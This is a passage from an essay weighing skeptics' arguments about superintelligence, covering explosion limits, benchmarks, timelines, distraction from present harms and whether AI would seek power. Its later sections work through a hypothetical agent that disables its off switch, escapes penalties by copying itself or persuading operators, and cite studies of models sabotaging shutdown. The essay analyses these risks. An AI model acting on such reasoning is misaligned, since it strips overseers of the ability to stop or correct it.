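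Van Rooij and colleagues also infer that every existing AI system fails to meet even their low standard. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, seem to contradict this, because they predict what people will write next much better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that AI systems look human-like only in loose tests, and that errors will overwhelm the systems as situations become more complex. They may be right, but their proof doesn't establish this, so they need evidence from tests.

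Even a sound proof would leave other routes open. Superintelligent machines would not have to behave like people, just as Deep Blue did not have to make Kasparov's mistakes. Dr. Ingenia also works only from people's behavior, not their brains, so the proof would not rule out brain emulation, the reproduction of a brain's workings in a computer. Chalmers rests his case for human-level AI mainly on this route. He guesses, while admitting that this is not science, that people will be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century, the remaining structure of the brain a century later, and a body and its surroundings a century after that.

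Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that the human "neurocognitive system" is too complex for anyone to emulate perfectly. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* replies that they have shown this to be impossible only in practice and with current mathematics, and that an intelligent machine may not need a perfect model. Human brains differ from one another and can still think.

### Could machines stop a little above human level?

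McDermott objects to the step from machines somewhat more intelligent than people to machines that surpass people as much as people surpass mice. He argues in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012), as quoted by Chalmers, that a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit." For example, increases of a half, a quarter, an eighth, and so on never add up to more than one.

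Chalmers replies that his argument defines each generation as more intelligent than the last by at least some fixed amount, so the increases cannot shrink toward nothing. This is correct, but it leaves open whether there will always be a next generation that much better. He concedes this, and says that the prospects for an explosion may depend largely on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a designer's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the machines it can design.

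McDermott also objects that no method of improving AI can work without limit. Chalmers answers that he needs a method to work only for the short step from human-level AI to something a little better. After that, he expects the machines to find new methods.

An invented example shows how much depends on the returns. Suppose the first machine able to improve AI has an ability of 100, in arbitrary units, its successor reaches 110, and each later gain is a fixed multiple of the one before.

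| Each gain as a multiple of the last | After 3 generations | After 10 | After 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 117.5 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 127 | 165 | 199 | 200 |
| 1 | 130 | 200 | 600 | None |
| 1.1 | 133 | 259 | 11,739 | None |

The bottom three rows are almost the same after three generations but very different after fifty, so a short run of progress is poor evidence of where the process will end.

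In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers cites Turing, who he says had a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person but designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence differs from the ability to design intelligent machines.

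Thorstad expects the gains from research to shrink. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because the semiconductor industry did far more research. The productivity of that research fell by a factor of eighteen. Replacing human researchers with machines may speed up research, but it won't make new easy discoveries available.

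He uses the same history against Bostrom, who treats the speed of improvement as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of making progress. If the machine itself supplies the effort, effort grows with its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if difficulty stays constant, and much faster if difficulty falls as intelligence rises. In Bostrom's model of the faster case, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. But if difficulty rises in step with intelligence, intelligence grows only linearly. Bostrom supported falling difficulty by supposing that computers had improved exponentially under roughly constant effort, which the semiconductor figures contradict.

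Even if gains don't shrink, fast growth could run into a bottleneck, a step that cannot speed up. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole can become at most ten times as fast.

Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" in which the machines that design faster chips also run on them. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and in theory speed becomes infinite after four years. If a tenth of the first cycle goes into building a factory, and this step always takes 2.4 months, the cycles last 24, 13.2, 7.8 and 5.1 months, and never drop below 2.4. Speed would then never become infinite, but it would eventually double about five times a year, a 32-fold annual increase. Machines would stay near human level only if the bottleneck were much tighter or physical limits stopped the process early.

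Thorstad thinks physical and economic limits will slow AI progress. He cites the energy chips consume, the billions of dollars a new factory costs, and transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. He also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than computing power. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing have brought only steady increases in a program's rating. However, this comparison depends on how skill is measured. Every 400 points on the usual chess scale multiply a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so a steadily rising rating means exponentially rising odds.

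These objections count more against a sudden intelligence explosion than against superintelligence itself. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he doesn't claim that an explosion is physically impossible. He argues that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs very strong evidence, and that its defenders haven't produced it. He has a point, since rapid growth often ends. He cites a well-known 1960 model that predicted the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

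But shrinking gains can still add up to a lot. In the second row of the table, each gain is smaller than the last, and ability still doubles. Whether machines stop near human level depends on how high the ceiling is, and Chalmers would find it extremely surprising if evolution had come close to it, though he admits he has no knockdown argument. He adds that speed and numbers could give machines much of their advantage over us even if the ceiling were low. He estimates that a being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs.

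### Are language models a dead end?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, believes that machines will one day be more intelligent than people. However, Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) reports that he calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

He has argued since 2022 that an intelligent machine needs a world model, an internal picture of how the world works that lets it predict the results of its actions and plan. He doubts that a machine can learn one from text alone, since a small child learns how objects move and fall long before learning to read.

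In talks from 2023 LeCun also argued that a language model's errors accumulate because it produces an answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* pieces stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and an answer of a thousand pieces, that is about 37 percent. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Recent models often violate the second assumption by checking their work and starting again when something looks wrong.

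LeCun's argument about world models is harder to test. If a language model succeeds at a task that seems to require a world model, he can say the task didn't require one, while his opponents can say the language model learned one from text.

### What can test scores settle?

AI systems quickly came to do well on two tests that had looked very resistant. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without telling it the rules. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5 percent, according to the revised version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Six months later, the foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

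The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model sees and remembers. The lower score comes from a standard harness that treats every company's model alike, and the higher one from a harness with memory-management features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI says its model "saturates" the test, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) attributes the higher score to the harness. The foundation prefers the lower score for comparing models and does not claim that either score shows AGI.

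The better figure depends on the question. Companies should all use the same harness when the aim is to find the best model, but it makes sense to include the added software when measuring what present methods can achieve, because engineers can always add it. If a language model needs better memory management to succeed, LeCun may be right that a language model alone isn't enough, but the remedy would be much less drastic than the one he proposes. A harness would be different if its authors had worked out part of the solution in advance, because they would deserve part of the credit.

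FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5 percent when the research organization Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, and then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. The figures are not strictly comparable, because by then Epoch had corrected errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and cut this set from 50 problems to 43. But even if every faulty problem had been unsolvable, correcting them would explain only a small part of the rise.

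These results are strong evidence against specific predictions. Anyone who said in March that language models would make no progress for years on puzzles whose rules they had to discover had been proved wrong by September. The earlier low scores showed only that nobody had succeeded yet, not that success was impossible.

The high scores don't refute the arguments from principle either. A Turing machine can solve any finite list of puzzles that have answers, so Bringsjord could accept a perfect score on every test that anyone will ever write. Van Rooij and colleagues' claim is about how difficulty grows as situations become more complex without limit, which no single test can measure. The scores also don't test their remark that AI will be "wrong in exponentially many situations", because it means wrong as an imitation of people. ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath reward correct answers, whether or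 not a human would have reached them the same way.

The scores don't prove that superintelligence is possible, either. People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, so a machine with a perfect score would only match them on one kind of puzzle. FrontierMath problems are well beyond most people's ability, but they cover only mathematics.

Thorstad's argument is easier to test with evidence of this kind, provided the scores are reported with the effort that went into achieving them. A rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in about six months could mean that progress is getting easier, or that it is getting harder and companies are spending much more to keep it going.

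## Is it too distant to deserve attention now?

Skeptics who say that superintelligence is too far off to worry about are basing a conclusion about priorities on a forecast. The conclusion could be wrong even if the forecast is right. People save for pensions they won't draw for forty years, because starting late would cost them more. If superintelligence were instead due in five years, and nobody could do anything useful about it in that time, the skeptics would be wrong about the timing but still right that working on it was a waste of effort.

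### Etzioni's poll

In March 2016, on behalf of Oren Etzioni, the AAAI sent 193 of its fellows Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked them, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows, or 41 percent, replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
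| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review. He described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts thought AI was a threat to humanity.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied that the poll had not asked about threats. Russell was one of the 54 who answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. Bostrom's book did not depend on superintelligence arriving early either, and Bostrom thought that expert surveys gave too little probability to late arrival dates. They wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change, since those are decades away too.

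Dafoe and Russell were right about the conclusion, but they barely challenged the forecast. The poll is weak even as a forecast, because a fellow who saw a one-in-five chance of superintelligence within 25 years would have ticked "more than 25 years", and so would one who expected it in the year 3000. Dafoe and Russell also read too much into the answers when they suggested the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence "inevitable", since those fellows had only given a date.

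Another example in the reply is the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The case shows that expert confidence can be very weak evidence when a single idea is missing. But we can't judge from one famous case how often experts are wrong in this way, and AI researchers spent decades being too optimistic.

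In his response, Etzioni apologized for quoting a fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He stood by his data and did not address the comparison with climate change.

### Is there anything to prepare for yet?

In a conference talk quoted in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016), Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison contains a better argument than that superintelligence is far off. "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" Ng wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*. He said AI was still very limited and almost all its value came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labeled. When a reporter for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* raised the fear that AI might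 wipe out humanity, Ng said he saw no "realistic path" to that outcome from the work he and his colleagues were doing.

Ng seems to argue that safety work has to be about a particular kind of machine, that nobody knows what kind a superintelligence would be, and that work done now will therefore probably be wasted. His readers have disagreed about whether he meant this or something more scornful. One participant in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online discussion of "unfriendly AI", observed that nobody could usefully work on overpopulation on Mars until several other things had happened, so Ng's analogy makes present worry look ridiculous as well as premature. The same discussion reports LeCun's milder view that people should talk about the problem but not act on it yet.

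The argument for waiting has some merit. An engineer in 1850 who wanted to make nuclear reactors safe could have done nothing useful, because nobody had discovered radioactivity. Later researchers will also know more, so a year of their work may be worth several years of ours.

Some work on the risks of superintelligence can start before anyone knows how such a machine would be designed. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener described the danger of giving a powerful machine the wrong objective, and that danger applies to any machine that pursues objectives. Training researchers and negotiating treaties also take years, whatever the design. And superintelligence might come with less warning than overpopulation on Mars, the comparison some skeptics use, since a Martian colony would have to reach ten thousand people before it reached ten million.

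Ng's argument was also stronger when he made it. *Superintelligence FAQ*, written around the same time to explain why people should worry, conceded that no AI could pass a first-grade reading test. Ten years later, companies are trying to reach superintelligence by improving the systems they already sell. Researchers can study the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 instead of imagining what an uncontrolled AI might do. But if LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, part of Ng's argument still holds, because a superintelligence may have little in common with those agents.

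### When does "it can wait" follow?

Suppose that preparing for superintelligence takes *L* years, and someone proposes to put off starting for ten. The delay makes no difference if superintelligence arrives within *L* years, because even a prompt start would have been too late. It also makes no difference after *L* + 10 years, because by then a delayed start would have finished. So the delay matters only if superintelligence arrives between those two dates. If *F*(*t*) is the probability that it arrives within *t* years, the probability that the delay matters is

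*F*(*L* + 10) − *F*(*L*).

The table applies this to three people with invented forecasts.

| | Arrives within 5 years | Within 15 | Within 25 | Delay matters if preparation takes 5 years | Delay matters if preparation takes 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects it soon | 50% | 80% | 88% | 30% | 8% |
| Expects it late, but is unsure | 5% | 20% | 35% | 15% | 15% |
| Expects it late, and is confident | 0% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

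The unsure skeptic and the confident one would both have told Etzioni "more than 25 years", but only the confident one would expect waiting to add little risk. If the arrival of superintelligence without preparation has a one-in-four chance of ending in catastrophe, and preparation would remove that chance, then by the unsure skeptic's estimate, delaying preparation by ten years adds almost 4 percentage points to the risk.

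When preparation takes 15 years, the unsure skeptic even has more to lose by waiting than the person who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who gives it an 80 percent chance of arriving within 15 years should think a 15-year program is probably too slow whenever it begins, and should look for something quicker. (This treats preparation as worthless until it is complete. If half-finished work helps, a prompt start is worth more to everybody.)

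Waiting can also be sensible without any confidence about when superintelligence will arrive. If preparation took two years and a reliable warning came five years ahead, everyone could wait for the warning. And if Ng were right that work begun now wouldn't be finished any sooner than work begun in ten years, nothing would be lost by waiting. A skeptic who makes either argument needs evidence about warnings or about research, and a forecast that superintelligence is far off doesn't provide it.

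### Where the forecasts stood in late 2026

The most prominent slow forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, dates the relevant survey to April and May 2026. According to Lee's summary of the definition, an AGI must outperform experts in the top 10 percent at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

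Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median probability of 80 percent that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The 2023 AI Impacts survey also gave 2047, though for a differently defined machine.

These dates are late but uncertain. Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, so the panel's answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, which resembles the unsure skeptic's view in the table. (Medians from different questions don't combine exactly, and superintelligence would presumably come later than AGI.) *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the panel, found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from the experts' own uncertainty and the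 other half from disagreement between them. Most of the forecasts still fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

The slow view is reasonable because the panel's definition covers nearly all desk work, and a system can be superb at programming but still worse than a good lawyer or manager at much of their job. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise expect AI to change the economy over decades.

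Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has much earlier dates for two differently defined milestones. As of 26 July 2026, it listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", a single system that can do things like hold a convincing typed conversation, score well on a college entrance test in mathematics and learn an old video game. It listed October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must pass a harder conversation test and use some robotics to assemble a model car from instructions.

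The fast view relies heavily on a measure called the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes successfully half the time. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, defines a task's length as its estimate of how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. As of May, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a warning that METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

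A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length. The tasks also come mostly from software and have answers that METR can check, while the work in many jobs has no such answers.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has used these horizons to predict when AI could replace a company's programmers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought horizons were doubling every four months, not every five and a half as he had assumed. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, which is 28 months at the faster rate and about 38 at the slower one.

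He also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. He requires an 80 percent success rate, and horizons at that rate are shorter than at lower rates. By August the group was describing "huge weaknesses" in the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

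Then in November METR published an estimate from inside Anthropic that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. The estimate included a guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's own scenario of runaway progress. They now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress. By this they mean, roughly, AI researchers that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human ones.

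| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a slowdown |

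None of these events is exactly superintelligence. Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 may come from differing definitions, because a company could automate its own research long before AI outperformed most lawyers and accountants.

The November forecast is fragile. It rests heavily on a single estimate with a wide range, and the low end of that range implies only modest acceleration. Its authors published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors. Their predicted dates have also shifted considerably. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. A discussion on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the group's own scoring during 2026 found only 17 percent of the speed-up that *AI 2027* had predicted by then. Either the speed-up then grew extremely fast or the two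 methods measure different things.

Recent experience nevertheless favors the forecasters who expected faster progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd himself has argued for timelines of years rather than decades, though he rates his own forecasts as too slow. Eighteen months of faster progress than most forecasters expected doesn't prove that the panel is wrong about 2050, but it makes it harder to dismiss the early dates on the grounds that enthusiasts always exaggerate.

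The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He still considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. The evidence supports at least the conclusion that in late 2026 a person could reasonably expect superintelligence to be decades away, but not be sure of it.

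### Does the subject distract from present harms?

Many people share Kate Crawford's complaint that talk of superintelligence distracts from the harm AI does today. In an editorial, the journal Nature told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* disputes that editorial.

This is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers can test parts of it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's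 benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, how large their impact would be, or some combination of these.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by a smaller amount in the third that could have been due to chance. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms. In all the groups, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

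One result did point toward distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, enough that some would look positive by luck. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it.

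The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least for the next few minutes. But a participant can give every harm the highest rating, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a month on one bill has a month less for the others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

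In *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, Grunewald (2023) examined what happened to the people and organizations working on present harms when public interest in existential risk jumped in the spring of 2023. Prominent critics gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Google searches for most of the relevant people and topics showed no clear effect, although interest in copyright seemed to fall as interest in existential risk rose.

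Their funding also held up. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

Grunewald discloses that he works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction. He calls each piece of evidence weak on its own and admits that his statistical model of the searches is wrong in some respects. Grants also take months to arrange, so he might have looked too early to see a decline. Attention and money for all AI topics were growing after the release of ChatGPT, so the critics' share may have shrunk while the amount they received went up.

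On policy, Grunewald points to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and to bills in Congress on deepfakes and workers' rights. He counts Britain's AI Safety Summit as some evidence on the other side, because three of its four roundtables on risk were related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues, who rely partly on his work, add that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

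These examples disprove the strongest version of the claim, that politicians have ignored present harms. They don't show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. A vetoed bill may itself be a case of distraction, since the legislature spent time on it and it never became law. To measure any distraction, someone would have to track hearings, staff time and amendments on extinction and on present harms, and compare them with those of a similar legislature that heard much less about extinction. Neither Grunewald nor Hoes and Gilardi attempted this. Their data also predate the alarm of autumn 2026, when extinction received far more public attention than in 2023.

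Grunewald came to think the argument about distraction was unimportant, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would mostly agree about how much attention to give them. He is right that the size matters a great deal. A legislator who puts the risk of extinction at one in a billion will see little reason to hold even one hearing on it, while one who puts it at one in sixteen will want hearings every week. But agreement about the risk wouldn't fully answer Crawford's complaint, because legislators also have to ask where a law would do some good, and they know much more about how to deal with a biased hiring program than about how to restrain a superintelligence.

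## Would it be harmless, or easy to control?

Skeptics who accept that superintelligence is possible, and perhaps near, usually argue either that it would be harmless by nature and need no restraint, or that it might be dangerous but still manageable, as a chain saw is. The first claim depends on what the machine would try to do, and the second on how well people could control it.

### Does a machine have to want anything?

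John Searle defended the first claim in a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, Hibbard (2014) quotes him as writing that superintelligent computers would have "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency." A computer manipulates symbols according to rules. Searle held that this can never amount to wanting something, which takes a conscious mind, so a computer can't decide to kill us. According to Levine's summary in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, the only danger left is that people will misuse computers, as they misuse other tools.

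Searle granted that consciousness doesn't matter if we only need a computer to fly a plane or win at chess. He thought it mattered to whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous, because a malicious machine would need a real motive. But the argument for worrying doesn't depend on malice. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without wanting to, in Searle's sense of wanting. Similarly, a program that picks whichever actions best serve some objective might seize a power station, and people would lose electricity whether or not the program was conscious. Yampolskiy makes the same reply. Searle's argument may show that we couldn't blame the machine, but it doesn't show that we would be safe from it.

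### Where would a drive to dominate come from?

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador have a better argument, which doesn't depend on consciousness. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), they write that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in our own evolution as violent primates. Intelligence helps achieve goals but doesn't supply them. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI never went through, so a machine would have only the goals we gave it. They point out that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates, which suggests that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Pinker has similarly argued that people who fear a takeover are projecting alpha-male psychology onto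 the idea of intelligence.

Bostrom agrees with the premise. His orthogonality thesis says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine could have the goal of curing malaria or of counting blades of grass. So the thesis gives no reason to expect either kindness or a desire for power.

Some people think that intelligence brings benevolence. According to Yampolskiy, they extrapolate from history, in which people became less violent and more inclusive as they advanced. But human brains have hardly changed over that period, so greater intelligence can't be what made people kinder. A more philosophical version of the view, which follows Kant, is that any fully rational being would recognize moral truths and act on them. Philosophers have disagreed about this for more than two centuries, so it would be unwise to risk humanity's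 future on it. Even a machine that cared impartially about all sentient beings might not think that humans should stay in charge.

The disagreement with LeCun and Zador is over a second idea, instrumental convergence. Bostrom argues that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, and acquiring resources, are useful for achieving almost any final goal. A machine could pursue them without any instinct for survival. For example, it could try to stay in operation because it can't do its job once somebody has switched it off.

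### An agent that gains by avoiding shutdown

Suppose a company gives an agent the single objective of delivering as many parcels as possible in 100 days. It delivers 100 a day. There is a 30 percent chance that its operators will switch it off for good after the tenth day. If the agent leaves the off switch alone, it can expect to deliver

0.7 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 7,300 parcels.

Disabling the switch would take the whole first day but guarantee the other 99, for a total of 9,900. Nobody told this agent to value its own survival, but the best way to achieve its objective is to stop its operators from turning it off. The same would be true if its objective were to deliver vaccines.

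Now suppose that the operators might catch it tampering and switch it off before it has delivered anything.

| Plan | Chance of getting caught | Expected parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | – | 7,300 |
| Disable the switch | 0% | 9,900 |
| Disable the switch | 10% | 8,910 |
| Disable the switch | 30% | 6,930 |

Even this single-minded agent does worse by tampering once its chance of getting caught exceeds about 26 percent. Monitoring can therefore deter it, as long as it can't outwit the monitors.

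LeCun answers examples like this in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. He says we would have to be extremely talented engineers to build a robot so effective at pursuing a goal, and "extremely stupid and careless" to leave out the obvious safeguards. A penalty of 3,000 parcels for touching the switch would solve the problem above. But the engineers would have to think of every form of tampering. The penalty would not apply to an agent that copied itself to another computer or persuaded its operators to go home early, because neither involves touching the switch.

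The agent's time horizon matters even more. If its goal covered only today's deliveries, it would lose 100 parcels by disabling the switch and gain nothing.

### Do trained systems behave like that agent?

Skeptics can accept this arithmetic and still deny that it describes anything people will build. The parcel agent compares plans and chooses the one with the highest expected score, whereas companies make a chatbot by training a network to predict text and then reinforcing the answers that people approve of. The result may be a collection of habits, some of them helpful, with no objective that covers the next 100 days. Alexander Kruel, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, adds that an AI is not a random pick from all possible minds, because it has to survive research and then the market, where customers will prefer products that better understand what they mean. Yampolskiy answers that a product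 can be better without being perfect, and that the market is full of bad software.

Training a system doesn't guarantee that it will behave well, though the skeptics are right that nobody can deduce its behavior from the mathematics of an ideal agent. In a comment on a post by the AI safety researcher Byrnes, Samuel Marks, who later backed Coxon, described how training could go wrong. Suppose a model's trainers press a thumbs-up button whenever they are happy with it. The model might come to care about making people happy, or about getting someone to press the button. Both goals produce the same behavior until the model finds a way to get at the button directly.

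LeCun and Zador were also writing before language models became the leading kind of AI. These models never had to compete for food or mates, but they learned from an enormous amount of text written by humans, who evolved under that competition. Just as a model imitates people's grammar, it may imitate their efforts to stay alive.

HumanProgress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* discusses the film computer that kills its crew to avoid disconnection. Real models do sometimes resist shutdown. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when told not to interfere with it. In some versions of the experiment, this happened in up to 97 percent of runs. The rate varied greatly with the wording of the instructions, which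 suggests that the models had no settled determination to survive. They may just have learned to put finishing the task first, but that is little comfort, since the parcel agent had no fear of death either.

Other researchers worry that evolution could give machines the drives that LeCun and Zador say they lack. If AI systems copied themselves with variations, the ones hardest to get rid of would become more common, as happens with antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) points out that, after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry describes a recent dispute with three scholars who had warned of "evolvable AI" in a leading scientific journal.

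Boudry argues that AI today is more like a domestic animal than a wild one. The HumanProgress article *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that designers, customers and regulators decide which systems survive, and that they mostly want friendly ones. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. But *The Selfish Machine*, which Boudry wrote with the philosopher Simon Friederich, concedes that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. Breeding also works only on traits that the breeder can see, such as calmness in bulls. A company that keeps the models with the best safety scores may get models that are good at safety tests but not necessarily safe.

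Intelligence alone doesn't make a machine want to dominate anyone, and a system with no goals beyond its current task has little reason to resist its operators. The much stronger claim that superintelligence would be harmless would hold if people built only systems of that limited kind, but companies are competing to sell agents that can work on one project for days or weeks.

### Could we teach it, and check what it learned?

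In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016), Goertzel proposed that an AGI would probably genuinely adopt human values if people taught it interactively while its intelligence was growing toward human level. *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), by Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, argues that a mathematical guarantee of safety is impossible because nobody can prove in advance how a machine that keeps learning will behave. But it also argues that any practical AGI would begin in a fairly harmless, baby-like state, and that its teachers could study and correct it as it grew.

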